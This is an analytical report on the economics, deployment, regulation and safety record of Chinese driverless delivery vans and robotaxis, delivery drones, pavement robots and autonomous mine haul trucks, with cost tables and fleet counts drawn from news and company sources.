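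## Delivery vans and robotaxis in Chinese cities

In July 2026, Aurora had only a handful of trucks running with nobody behind the wheel, while Chinese companies already had tens of thousands of small vans on city streets with nobody aboard. Most of these vans have no driver's cab. They are roughly cargo boxes on electric chassis, with cameras and lidar to detect what is around them. They usually carry parcels from a courier company's sorting depot to neighbourhood stations, where couriers or customers collect them. They are slow because cities cap their speed at limits ranging from 15 to 45 km/h, according to 大河报's *交警吐槽“它听不懂人话，根本不听指挥* (2026).

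The same newspaper describes how a postal station in Luoyang uses its one van. Staff set the route and departure times on a phone or computer. The van goes out after 8:30, when the worst of the rush hour is over, and each run between stations takes about half an hour. It sounds a warning when something is about two metres away and stops at about one and a half metres. In a year it had almost no accidents, but it froze twice on the road after braking hard, and each time someone from the station had to go out to it.

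### What a van costs

Neolix, one of the two largest makers of driverless delivery vans, said in 2025 that a van cost it less than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) to build, down from 300,000–500,000 yuan in 2021 (Browning 2026, *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*). Its main rival, Zelos (九识, Jiushi), launched a small model, the E6, in 2025 at an advertised price of 19,800 yuan, plus a subscription of about 1,800 yuan a month for the driving software. Over five years the subscription adds up to about 108,000 yuan, more than five times the price of the vehicle.

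Zelos says opening a new route also used to require high-definition mapping, which cost hundreds of yuan per kilometre and took more than a month. 紫牛新闻's *无人配送“即买即用”成真 九识智能率先实现L4无图规模化量产* (2026) reports the company's claim that its newer software uses ordinary road-level navigation maps, which cuts the mapping cost to almost nothing and the wait to days. If that holds up outside the company's demonstrations, a small-town courier depot could start a route without waiting for a survey.

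### One postal run

China Post runs a driverless van between a delivery depot in Daqing and a branch four kilometres away (苏 2026, *智邮驰骋黑土地*). Nobody has published the route's load or cost. A reasonable stand-in for the load is the average in Changsha, where 40 postal vans deliver more than 5,000 items a day, or about 125 per van (刘 and 盛 2026, *长沙邮政无人配送车日投递量超5000件*). The next table puts 125 parcels on one eight-kilometre round trip. The half-hour of driving matches the Luoyang van, and the handling times are assumptions.

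| Job | Minutes | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Load at the depot, 10 seconds a parcel | 21 | Depot staff |
| Drive there and back | 30 | The van |
| Unload at the branch, 10 seconds a parcel | 21 | Branch staff |
| Hand over to customers, 1 minute a parcel | 125 | Couriers or counter staff |

Driving, the part the van automates, takes 30 of the 197 minutes, or 15%. With 250 parcels aboard, that share would fall to 8%, because handling time would double while driving time stayed the same. A fuller van therefore costs less per parcel, but automation removes a smaller share of the labour.

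Suppose an E6 van's price and subscription come to about 2,100 yuan a month, and charging, insurance and repairs add 900. The total is about 3,000 yuan a month, or 100 a day. Suppose a driver with an ordinary van costs 9,000 yuan a month, or 300 a day.

| Cost per parcel, in yuan | One trip a day (125 parcels) | Four trips a day (500 parcels) |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless van | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Driver employed only for this route | 2.40 | 0.60 |
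| Driver who makes eight such trips a day on various routes | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A driverless van is much cheaper than a driver who has nothing else to do, but it is cheaper than a driver with plenty of other work only when it makes at least three trips a day. A depot with one short run and a courier already going that way would save nothing by buying a van.

Shenzhen's figures suggest savings of about this size. A local industry association's report for July 2026, analysed in 虎嗅's *节约成本数百万，无人车带来的麻烦谁买单？* (2026), records 3.17 million driverless deliveries worth about 27 million yuan, with savings of about 3.1 million yuan. That is about 1 yuan saved per delivery, on an average value of 8.5 yuan. Since 8.5 yuan is close to the full price of sending a parcel in China, the saving is around a tenth of the total, as one would expect if most of the work is not driving.

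### Sold, delivered and working

China had 47,000 unmanned delivery vans at the end of March 2026, according to a logistics branch of the China Communications and Transportation Association quoted by 紫牛新闻. Zelos had 53% of them, counting those of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, which agreed in January to combine its driverless unit with Zelos. In September, 虎嗅 reported that the total was above 50,000 and that Neolix had 17,000 vans in China, about 36% of the market. The third maker, 白犀牛 (White Rhino), is far behind. The courier company SF Express, the retailer JD and the food-delivery company Meituan also run vans.

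In October, Browning reported Neolix's own figure of more than 30,000 vans in over 320 cities and more than 20 countries. That is about 13,000 more than the 17,000 figure, and it is unlikely that so many are abroad. The 17,000 is 36% of 47,000, so it probably dates from the spring, and Neolix has been growing fast since. In 雷峰网's *奇瑞长安东风集体入局，无人配送是「真风口」还是「新泡沫」？*, a manager at the van maker Yika says sales across the industry rose seven- or eightfold in 2025 and then two- or threefold again in 2026. The manager's company sells vans, but the fleet counts fit the claim reasonably well.

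Zelos's announcements in November and December show that a headline number can include many different things. In *九识与易咖智车再签万台合作 九识大脑赋能超4万台车*, a Zelos vice-president broke down the company's figure of 40,000 vehicles for 袁 (2026).

| What the number counts | Zelos's figure |
|---|---|
| Driving kits that Yika may take in future | 10,000, which is a plan |
| Yika vans fitted with Zelos's system, first batch | 2,000, still in delivery |
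| All vehicles with the system installed | Over 40,000 |
| Of which delivery vans | About 30,000 |
| Of which sweepers, patrol vehicles, mine vehicles and others | Over 10,000 |
| Vans in Zelos's own city fleets, which sell transport to customers | Over 5,000 in 50 cities |
| Vans that work on a given day | Not published |

The last row can be estimated from mileage. Zelos reported a total of 250 million kilometres in early September (郑, 2026, *从一台车出发到三百城，九识成为城市治理的「运力底座」*) and more than 300 million in mid-November. That is about 50 million kilometres in 67 days, or 25 km a day for each of 30,000 vans. This equals about three trips a day on the Daqing route, the point where the van starts to beat a busy driver. The average would also fit a fleet in which half the vans drive 50 km a day and the other half are idle.

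Zelos expects its own fleets to bring in more than $100 million a year by early 2027 (刘, 2026, *九识AI运力服务规模持续扩大，预计2027年初ARR有望突破1亿美元*). With 5,000 vans, that would be about 11,000 yuan per van per month, more than the total for the driver and van in the cost example. Either Zelos plans a much bigger fleet within months or the forecast is too high.

The State Post Bureau, which regulates couriers, has not published a count of driverless vans with its plans for them. In June 2026 it was still calling for faster "pilot" use of unmanned vehicles, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家邮政局：加快推进无人车、无人机等在邮政快递行业试点应用* (2026). Its network handled more than 200 billion parcels in 2025, and it plans for 290 billion in 2030, as 人民日报's *未来五年，寄递网如何由大到强* (2026) reports. If 60,000 vans each carried 125 items a day, as in Changsha, they would move about 1.4% of the 2025 volume. At 750 items a day each, they would move about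 8%. The vans' share is therefore probably below 10%, and they cover only one short leg of each parcel's journey.

### Licences, complaints and crashes

Chinese traffic law divides vehicles into motor and non-motor, and driverless delivery vans fit neither class. 黄 (2026), in *无人配送车如何罚谁担责？*, explains that a powered vehicle that carries goods counts as a motor vehicle, but a motor vehicle needs a licensed driver. The vans are also too heavy and powerful for the rules on non-motor vehicles. Cities have therefore written their own rules. Nanchang issued 147 special plates in 2025. Beijing requires a test on a closed course and at least 3 million yuan of liability cover. Zhengzhou's airport zone keeps the vans in cycle lanes at no more than 15 km/h, or at the right-hand edge of the road where there is no cycle lane.

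A national standard from the Ministry of Public Security, which took effect on 1 July 2026, calls for crash tests, special plates, compulsory insurance and a tamper-proof recorder that keeps at least the 90 seconds before a crash. But the standard is only a recommendation, so police can use it to judge a van's behaviour but not to issue a fine. In May, police in Jiangxi stopped a van that had a homemade number plate and was off its permitted route. They could impound it and summon the company, but officers told 黄 that no rule allowed them to write a ticket.

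Most complaints are about vans that stop and stay stopped.

- In November a vegetable van in Xi'an sat at a green light for several minutes with buses queuing behind it. The operator blamed a phantom obstacle, and someone in the control room had to intervene, according to 后浪视频's *无人配送车停路口不走，多辆公交车被堵* (2026).
- On a narrow road in August, a van and a lorry faced each other for about 20 minutes. People at the scene finally fetched a forklift and carried the van away, as 快科技's *无人快递车硬闯路政围挡* (2026) recounts.
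- On a one-way street in Shenzhen, several vans queued behind a broken-down bus while other drivers reversed or went round it, until staff steered the vans out. 翁 (2026), in *多辆自动物流车“趴窝”堵路？*, later followed a van for four kilometres and saw it change lanes and wait at lights competently, with some dithering at turns.

It is rarer, but worse, for driverless vehicles to move when they should not. A Zelos van in Xi'an drove the wrong way past a school-run queue and blocked a bus. *西安一无人配送车高峰期逆行挡停公交车 无人车公司：已关机调试* (马, 2026) reports that the company switched the van off and attributed the error to how someone had set the route. Another, in Hohhot, drove at the barriers of a road closure while workers waved at it. Its operator said that rain or dirt on the sensors can hide traffic cones. Roadworks also caused Waymo's freeway recall, and in August 2025 one of Baidu's robotaxis fell into a construction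 pit in Chongqing with a passenger aboard. A police officer in Henan told 大河报 about a van that kept pushing forward on a green light while officers were holding traffic for schoolchildren. The officers eventually moved the children so that the van could leave.

In June 2026 a driverless van in Qingdao ran into the back of a Tesla, which hit the lorry in front. Police held the van's operator entirely responsible. The operator had bought 3 million yuan of public liability cover, which is meant for places like shopping centres, although the city required 5 million yuan of cover for road operation. 孔 (2026), in *无人车追尾事故敲响新业态治理警钟*, blames the company for cutting costs and the regulators for checking only the paperwork. The new national standard requires proper cover for new vans but gives existing ones 13 months to comply, so many could lack it until August 2027.

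Shenzhen's association reported 0.35 accidents per 10,000 km for driverless vans in July, or about seven accidents over the month's 200,000 km. Ordinary cars in Chinese cities have 1.5 to 2 per 10,000 km, but 虎嗅 rightly warns against comparing the two, since the vans go no faster than 30 km/h and keep to side roads and quiet hours. Shenzhen's rate equals 56 accidents per million miles, nine times Waymo's collision rate in California. That comparison is also unreliable. The Chinese rate for human drivers converts to more than 240 per million miles, so the Chinese counts must include scrapes that American statistics leave out.

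The association also rated 91.8% of the vans' operation as compliant with the rules. It recorded 60 complaints, mostly about parking, because no city plan gives these vans a place to stop. When a van blocks a road, police phone the operator, and Shenzhen expects someone to be there within 15 minutes. This expectation, like the warning-triangle rule for American trucks, requires staff on standby near the vehicles.

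Drivers have objected less visibly than residents. In 2024 a Wuhan taxi company petitioned the authorities to restrict Baidu's robotaxis, which were charging far less than its taxis. According to headlines listed with 每日经济新闻's *九识CEO孔旗：物理AI正成为资本配置新重心，无人驾驶货运出海已不再是单一产品输出* (2026), van operators in Qingdao were offering in May 2026 to carry goods more than 30 km for 9.9 yuan, while people in the business insisted that they were bringing drivers work, not taking it. A van that costs 100 yuan a day would need ten such trips, or 300 km, to cover its costs, so the price is presumably promotional unless each trip carries several customers' goods.

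### Robotaxi fleets

Pony.ai (小马智行) had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It had reported 1,975 with its second-quarter results (Pony AI (2026)). Its target of 3,500 by the end of December requires another 732, which looks reachable because it added nearly 800 between the two reports. The fleet appears to include cars that Pony.ai has sold to partners.

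| Company | Fleet | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (30 September) | Aims to be in 20 cities by the end of 2026 |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 (31 October), about 600 of them in the Middle East | 21 rides per car per day in China |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Not given with its third-quarter results | 34 million km in the quarter, 390 million km in all, 30 cities |

Apollo Go's 34 million kilometres are about 21 million miles, or roughly two fifths of what Waymo drove in the second quarter. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, calls them "autonomous" kilometres, a term that could include driving with a safety operator. Apollo Go's 30 cities include London, where it is only testing its cars. In September, 虎嗅 counted 22 Chinese cities where Apollo Go runs without anyone in the car.

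WeRide's 21 rides a day per car is close to the 24 or so that Waymo's California cars averaged in September, but it may apply to only part of the fleet. WeRide earned just over 100 million yuan from robotaxis in the third quarter, more than 90% of it abroad, according to 文远知行's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That leaves about 10 million yuan for China, which at 20 yuan a ride would be 500,000 rides, enough for about 260 cars at 21 rides a day. WeRide has well over a thousand cars outside the Middle East, most of them presumably in China. Either many of those cars give few paid rides, or fares are very low, or partners keep most of the money.

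Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November that robotaxis' safety record was about ten times better than human drivers' (凤凰网, *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍*, 2026). He did not say how the figure was calculated. Pony.ai's insurance premiums are somewhat better evidence, because an insurer that misjudges the risk of crashes loses money. Pony.ai says the premium for one of its newest cars is about 40% of that for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

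### Positive unit economics and three people per hundred cars

A company has positive unit economics when each vehicle earns more than it costs to run. Pony.ai announced this for Guangzhou in November 2025 and for Shenzhen in February 2026, and WeRide followed in Guangzhou in the third quarter. Pony.ai's calculation includes depreciation of the car and its equipment, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff, according to 虎嗅's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). It excludes research, headquarters, opening new cities and expanding abroad. Pony.ai made a gross profit of $7.9 million in the third quarter, against operating expenses of $76.6 million. WeRide published no profit or loss per vehicle, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026).

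This measure includes the right workers for a labour count, but it is based on their wages, not their hours. A Guangzhou depot worker earns much less than one in San Francisco, so a Chinese fleet could break even with several times as many people per car as an American one.

Lou Tiancheng, Pony.ai's chief technology officer, says that 100 robotaxis need only three people for daily operations. The company hasn't made clear whether the three include remote assistants or engineers, or whether they are three employees or three posts staffed around the clock, which would take nearly 13 full-time workers. Waymo's 70 agents for 3,000 cars come to 2.3 posts per 100 cars for remote assistance alone, so three posts would be a believable number for remote help. It is not believable that three employees could do all the charging, cleaning, repair and recovery.

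Pony.ai's staffing supports the same conclusion. At the end of 2025 it had 481 people in operations. Even divided by the 1,975 robotaxis it reported the following August, that is 24 per 100 cars. Counting staff who work on trucks or testing inflates this ratio, while leaving out contractors lowers it. WeRide's numbers would be even harder to interpret because its partners abroad buy the cars and do the local work. None of the van companies has published a comparable ratio.

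### Whether vans are better evidence about freight

Delivery vans appear to be a much better guide than robotaxis to how far freight can run without people. They carry goods, they have no seat for a safety operator, and businesses buy them to save money. They also outnumber Chinese robotaxis several times over. A hospital in the northern county of Suibin already receives medicines by driverless van, and a data centre in a large city could receive replacement drives the same way.

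The delivery vans are weak evidence about driving, though. A van at 30 km/h can deal with almost any doubt by stopping, even if it holds up the buses behind it. A loaded truck on a freeway can't do that, and a forklift can't move it out of the way. The vans' fixed routes are also short and urban, while most power stations and chip-materials plants are far from a courier depot. Robotaxis handle faster and messier traffic, so they are the better test of the software, even though they don't carry the freight that power stations need.

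The vans work because they drive slowly on fixed routes, so their numbers can't be extrapolated to highways. The numbers do support the narrower conclusion that driverless vehicles can be cheap enough for ordinary companies to buy by the thousand wherever a vehicle can stop safely. That probably includes factory sites and industrial parks as well as side streets.

Heavier vehicles would be a better test of how far freight can run without people. Zelos launched a 2.5-tonne van in September 2026, and Pony.ai has begun early deployments of a driverless light truck with logistics customers in China's largest cities. These vehicles could carry pallets. A forklift driver loads a pallet in a minute or two, while 125 loose parcels take 21 minutes. With pallets, driving would be a much larger share of the work, so removing the driver would save more of it, though people would still have to drive the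 forklifts at each end.

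## Delivery drones and pavement robots

Delivery drones and pavement robots carry much less than the Chinese vans. Most of the drones lift 2 to 4 kg, and a typical pavement robot, a wheeled cooler-sized box that travels at walking pace, carries about 10 kg. But people have to unload the vans, while a drone drops the parcel at the customer's home without anyone's help.

### From order to drop

Most home deliveries by drone start at a shop or small warehouse with a launch site on the roof or in the car park.

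| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | Items come off the shelf and go into a box within the drone's weight limit | Shop or warehouse worker |
| Power | The drone recharges on its pad, or someone swaps the battery | The pad, or a site worker |
| Loading | The box goes into the drone or onto its line | Site worker |
| Route approval | Software plans the route and compares it with other operators' flights | Software, with a remote pilot responsible |
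| Flight | The drone navigates and keeps clear of other aircraft | The drone, while a remote pilot watches many flights |
| Drop | The box comes down by line, by release or on a landing | The drone, and the customer picks up the box |
| Breakdown | The drone lands early or crashes | A field crew goes out to fetch it |

A drone's remote pilot rarely steers it but can tell it to wait, turn back or land. This is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving.

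Many planes and helicopters broadcast their position by radio, using equipment called ADS-B Out, and a drone can pick up these signals to avoid the aircraft. Some small aircraft broadcast nothing, so the drone also needs its own way of detecting them. Zipline, an American company that started by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, uses microphones for this, while Amazon uses cameras.

Operators hand over packages in different ways. Zipline's home-delivery drone hovers about 100 metres up and lowers a pod on a tether. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, also uses a tether, but from a much lower height. Amazon's drone releases the box from about four metres. In China, the food-delivery company Meituan usually flies meals to a pick-up kiosk, and a courier often has to carry the meal from the restaurant to the launch pad first. Customers have to walk to the kiosk, but the drone doesn't need to find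 a safe spot in a yard or shared courtyard, which Popular AI (2026), in *Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day*, thinks will be the hardest problem for home delivery.

### Pavement robots

A restaurant worker puts the order in the robot and shuts the lid, which locks. The robot drives itself along the pavement using cameras and other sensors. Starship, the largest operator, builds six-wheeled robots that can tilt themselves up a kerb, while other robots depend on dropped kerbs. At a crossing the robot waits for a signal or a gap in traffic, and it can call a remote helper if it can't tell whether the road is clear. The customer comes outside, unlocks the lid with a phone and takes out the food. Staff charge, clean and repair the robots, and go out to any that tip over or get stuck.

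Coco, a Los Angeles company, first used remote drivers to steer its robots and has since automated more of the driving. Its early deliveries are therefore poor evidence of what a robot can do alone, even though nobody walked beside the robots.

### How many deliveries

Zipline has the best-documented count. It passed two million deliveries in January 2026, according to Zipline (2026), and 2.5 million by mid-July, according to *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026), an average of about 2,900 a day between the two dates. In June, Wing announced "well over one million" deliveries in a release that sUAS News (2026) reprinted as *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*. Amazon gives more publicity to its target of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030 than to its total so far. The figures for Meituan and the pavement robots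 below are at least a year old, and those fleets have probably grown.

| Operator | Deliveries or fleet | Load | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline | 2.5 million (July 2026) | 1.8 kg long-range, 3.6 kg home | About 80 km long-range, 16 km home |
| Wing | Over 1 million (June 2026) | 2.3 kg | About 10 km |
| Amazon Prime Air | No recent total | 2.3 kg | About 12 km |
| Meituan | Over 450,000 (end of 2024) | 2.4 kg | About 5 km |
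| Starship | Over 9 million (October 2025) | 10 kg | About 6 km |
| Serve | 2,000 robots (December 2025) | About 23 kg | About 3 km |
| Coco | Over 500,000 (mid-2025) | A few bags of food | A few km |

Adding drone operators' delivery totals to retailers' totals would count many flights twice. Walmart reports more than 2 million drone deliveries in *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation* (Ohlemeier, 2026), but Wing and Zipline flew many of them and include them in their own totals.

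The same release credits Zipline with 150 million commercial miles "without a major safety incident", a phrase it doesn't define. If Zipline had made about 3 million deliveries by then, it averaged 50 miles per delivery. Its home-delivery drones make round trips of at most 20 miles, so most of the distance must come from long-range flights, largely to African hospitals and clinics. The mileage is therefore good evidence about flying over countryside but weaker evidence about flying over American suburbs.

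Starship's total deliveries rose from 8 million in April 2025 to 9 million in October, which is only about two a day for each of its 2,700 robots. Many of the robots work on university campuses, which empty over the summer, so the yearly average is probably higher.

American carriers handle more than 20 billion parcels a year. In early 2026 Zipline's pace, including its flights abroad, was about one delivery for every 20,000 of those parcels. Uber and Zipline want to reach a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, which is 350 times that pace. Deliveries would have to double every five months for three and a half years. Zipline has money to pursue the target. STAT Times' *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $21.5 billion in November, nearly three times the January figure. That valuation also gives Zipline a strong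 reason to advertise growth.

Drone delivery reaches far fewer people than companies plan to cover. Wing and Walmart aim to reach 40 million people from over 270 stores by 2027, but only a little over 3 million customers had access by October 2026, as Compton (2026) notes in *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities*. Walmart has since agreed to add 300 Zipline sites. The count of customers with access may also include people who have never ordered anything by drone.

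### Pilots per drone and the rules on flying out of sight

Drone delivery saves labour by flying aircraft beyond the pilot's visual line of sight and by giving each pilot many aircraft. Wing has reportedly had permission for one pilot to watch up to 32 drones. A pilot with all 32 in the air would add 0.03 support hours per flight-hour, compared with 0.25 if only four were in the air.

American rules normally require a small commercial drone to stay within its pilot's sight. To carry goods for customers beyond that range, a company needs the kind of certificate that a charter airline holds, plus exemptions from rules written for aircraft with people aboard. Only seven companies have been certified to deliver packages this way since 2019, according to Gayed (2026), in *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*, an investment newsletter that argues for quicker deregulation.

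The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, proposed a replacement called Part 108 in August 2025. It would set no fixed number of drones per person. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a "flight coordinator" could handle as many as is safe in both normal and emergency conditions. Emergencies would probably limit the number. One person can easily watch 32 drones on a calm day, but a sudden storm could make all 32 need attention at once, much as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. The coordinators wouldn't need pilot certificates, because the FAA expects the flights to be largely automated (DroneXL, 2025).

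Supply Chain Dive describes two levels of approval:

- A permit would cover up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) each, including over suburbs.
- A certificate would allow drones of up to 110 pounds (50 kg) over any neighbourhood, including city centres, after a fuller FAA review.

The largest operators would need certificates rather than permits. Amazon's current drone weighs about 38 kg with its parcel, which is too heavy for a permit. With four drones at each of its 270 planned stores, Wing would have over a thousand aircraft, too many for a permit.

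The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way. A crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, although not near airports or over the most crowded areas. A small plane's pilot may struggle to see a drone in time to yield. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on this point, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions. The final rule had been with White House reviewers since 10 July and was still unpublished on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

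China has had national drone regulations since January 2024. A delivery company needs an operating certificate from the aviation authority, and flights in controlled airspace, which covers much of any large city, need approval. In 2025 the authority gave Meituan a nationwide certificate.

The European Union puts most flights beyond the pilot's sight in its "specific" category. The operator scores the risk of meeting other aircraft and the risk to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and the number of people below. The two scores determine how much evidence of safety a national authority will ask for. The EU therefore has no single number of drones per pilot either, and each operator has to justify its own.

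### Crashes, noise and bans

In November 2026 an Amazon drone delivered shampoo in suburban Detroit, then hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller, got tangled in power lines and came down on a garage, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. Another Amazon drone had snapped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, a year earlier. Thin cables are common around houses and hard for cameras to detect.

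Two earlier cases show that drones can share faults, as Waymo's cars did on the freeway. In October 2025 two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. In December 2024 two crashed during tests in Oregon because rain caused faulty lidar readings, which led their software to register a landing and shut off the motors in mid-air. Amazon stopped deliveries for about two months while it fixed the software.

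Noise has probably slowed the spread of delivery drones as much as crashes have. After the Detroit crash, residents complained that the drones were "worse than leaf blowers" (IBTimes UK, *Worse Than Leaf Blowers*, 2026). In October, Amazon paused a plan for drone delivery in Connecticut when officials raised concerns about noise, wildlife and the lack of public involvement (Ryan, *Amazon Pauses Connecticut Drone Delivery Plan*, 2026).

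Pavement robots get in people's way. In 2019 Starship briefly withdrew its robots from Pittsburgh after a student in a wheelchair reported that one had blocked the dropped kerb and left her stuck in the road. San Francisco restricted pavement robots to a handful of test permits in 2017, and Toronto banned them in 2021. Cities can do this fairly easily because they control their pavements, while American cities have much less say over the airspace that drones use.

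### One van's parcels by drone

Suppose a van driver delivers 150 parcels in an eight-hour day, 110 weighing 1 kg each and 40 weighing 8.5 kg each, for a total of 450 kg. A drone carries one parcel at a time, up to 2.3 kg.

| How to count | Drone flights |
|---|---|
| One flight per parcel | 150 |
| The same 450 kg, at 2.3 kg a flight | 196 |
| A van filled to a limit of 1,200 kg | 522 |
| Parcels that the drone could actually lift | 110, with 40 left behind |

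Drones could take 73% of the parcels but only 24% of the weight. The 110 flights would keep three drones busy for about nine hours if each flight takes ten minutes and each stop for loading and charging takes five. Loading takes a site worker 1.8 hours at a minute a parcel, and piloting adds 0.6 hours with one pilot per 32 drones. A van driver would spend nearly six hours on the same parcels, but someone still has to drive the other 40 to many of the same streets, so the labour saved is less than the difference between these figures.

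A Starship-sized robot could carry any of the 150 parcels. At 6 km/h, delivering one parcel 2 km away and returning takes 40 minutes, so all 150 would take 100 robot-hours, or ten robots working for ten hours. Customers would have to come out and unload their own parcels.

These vehicles are good at delivering small, light, urgent goods. Rwanda had two Zipline hubs making up to 500 deliveries a day in 2022, and a study that year found that drones consistently beat road deliveries of blood, as Contrary Research notes. Like the Chinese vans, a drone could take replacement hard drives to a data centre, about three at a time. In November 2026 the FAA authorised Skyways to fly from Shell's coastal base in Louisiana to an offshore energy platform, where a missing small part can require a helicopter trip. In all these cases the goods have to be in stock at the launch site, so a truck and driver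 have usually carried them most of the way.

Delivery drones cannot carry heavy supplies such as a full rack of AI servers, which weighs more than a tonne, or a large power-station transformer, which can weigh hundreds of tonnes. The proposed American rule also restricts fuel deliveries because fuel is a hazardous cargo. Even without that restriction, keeping a one-megawatt diesel generator running at full load would take about 100 drone flights an hour, day and night. Such a generator, enough to back up a small data centre, burns about 225 kg of fuel an hour, and one road tanker carries enough to run it for more than four days.

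## Mines and ports

Mines and ports move heavy cargo that drones and delivery vans can't. Komatsu, the Japanese machinery maker, has sold a driverless system for mine haul trucks since 2008, twelve years before Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. Its most common model carries 290 tonnes.

A mining company owns the pit, the roads and the trucks, so it can widen a road or close it to other traffic without asking a city. The trucks repeat the same loop between a shovel and a dump, and everyone on site has had safety training. The company also keeps all the savings, which are large because a truck that works day and night needs several drivers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *Unmanned driving system under 5G network conditions at Bayan Obo Iron Mine* that each truck usually needs three or four, and that the workforce is ageing and few young people want to join it. Container terminals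 have much the same advantages, since they are fenced off and their vehicles shuttle over the same few hundred metres between ships and stacks.

### How a driverless haul truck gets around

Systems differ between suppliers, but most follow roughly the same sequence.

1. The truck works out where it is from satellite signals. A base station at a known point broadcasts corrections, which cut the error from metres to centimetres.
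2. Control software picks a shovel and a dump for the truck, which then follows an assigned lane on a map of the mine, as Caterpillar's *Autonomous Haulage* explains. The map needs constant updating because digging moves the roads.
3. The truck asks a central traffic controller, which is software that people supervise, for permission to enter the next stretch of lane. The controller reserves the stretch for that truck and frees it once the truck has passed. If the radio link fails, the truck stops before the end of the stretch it already holds.
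4. At the shovel, the operator marks where the truck should stand, fills it and sends it off.
5. The controller also assigns each truck a place to dump. At the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, the software chooses these places in advance and tells the whole fleet when a truck has parked, according to Huawei's *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks*.
6. If the sensors detect something unexpected, the truck stops. Often someone has to drive out and look at it.

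Junctions are harder, because the best truck to send first depends on queues elsewhere in the pit. *Cooperative Right-of-Way Assignment for Autonomous Mining Trucks* (2026) describes a machine-learning method that coordinates several junctions at once, and reports tests in simulation and at a large mine in Inner Mongolia.

The reservations matter because a truck's own sensors don't always see far enough. Yimin's trucks can reliably perceive about 40 metres in heavy snow or a sandstorm, and their top speed is 50 km/h. At that speed, with one second to react and fairly firm braking on gravel (0.3 g), a truck needs about 47 metres to stop. In such weather it therefore has to slow down or rely on the controller's information that the lane is empty.

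Driverless mining trucks usually work in a closed zone. Any other vehicle needs permission to enter and must carry a transmitter that shows the trucks its position. Staff in light vehicles, called pit patrollers, inspect the roads and check whatever has stopped a truck. International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025) describes newer systems that need fewer patrollers and let manned machines mix with driverless ones, which is already happening in China.

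Much of the danger comes from mixing driverless and manually driven vehicles. Langford, writing in the mining magazine Skillings, summarises a University of Queensland paper that documents trucks losing grip on wet roads, staff drawing a zone's boundary in the wrong place, and bad encounters with manually driven water carts. Another risk described in the paper is that controllers may be constantly interrupted while responsible for several machines.

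### How many trucks there are

The data company GlobalData keeps the most useful worldwide count of autonomous mining trucks. It tracked 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*). The trade magazine Mining Technology has published GlobalData's figures by country for 2022, 2024 and 2025.

| Date | China | Australia | Canada | Chile |
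|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 69 | 706 | 177 | 33 |
| July 2024 | 562 | 927 | Not given | Not given |
| July 2025 | 2,090 | 1,024 | 344 | 208 |
| July 2026 | 3,843 | Second | Third | Fourth |

The total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still carry a driver, so it overstates driverless operation. It also seems to miss trucks in China. People's Daily (2026) reported more than 4,000 driverless trucks running there at the end of 2025, seven months before GlobalData counted 3,843. An August article in People's Daily calls the 4,000 figure incomplete and says the number has roughly doubled every year. At that rate, China would have had about 6,000 by July 2026 and would end the year with about 8,000, short of the 10,000 the China National Coal Association had forecast for 2026.

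Suppliers' totals are harder to compare because they count different things. Caterpillar (2026) had 827 driverless trucks in operation at the end of 2025, up from 690 a year earlier. Komatsu (2026) commissioned its 1,000th in April 2026, but that total goes back to 2008 and could include retired trucks. Two Chinese suppliers of driving systems publish deliveries. EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks, as Skillings notes, and CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 by August, according to Gonzalez (2026). Together they have delivered more than 4,900, well above GlobalData's figure for all of China. Some of the delivered trucks were probably abroad, waiting to enter service or still working with a driver.

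China has more driverless trucks than the rest of the world combined, but they can carry less in total. Most are small wide-body models, and Huawei describes the 90-tonne payload of the trucks at Yimin as a record for a driverless electric truck. Even if all 3,843 Chinese trucks carried 90 tonnes, one load from each would total about 350,000 tonnes. The 1,841 trucks elsewhere, at perhaps 250 tonnes each, would carry 460,000 tonnes.

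Driverless machines are still a small minority of mining equipment worldwide. According to Mining Technology, GlobalData has estimated that 4.2% of key mining equipment is autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely operated, and that the share among Australian haul trucks is well over 10%.

### Whether driverless trucks move more

According to People's Daily, two Chinese coal mines reported that driverless trucks were 98% and 107% as efficient as manned ones. The trial trucks at Yimin reached 120% by 2024, according to Mining Technology. All these figures come from companies with a stake in the project.

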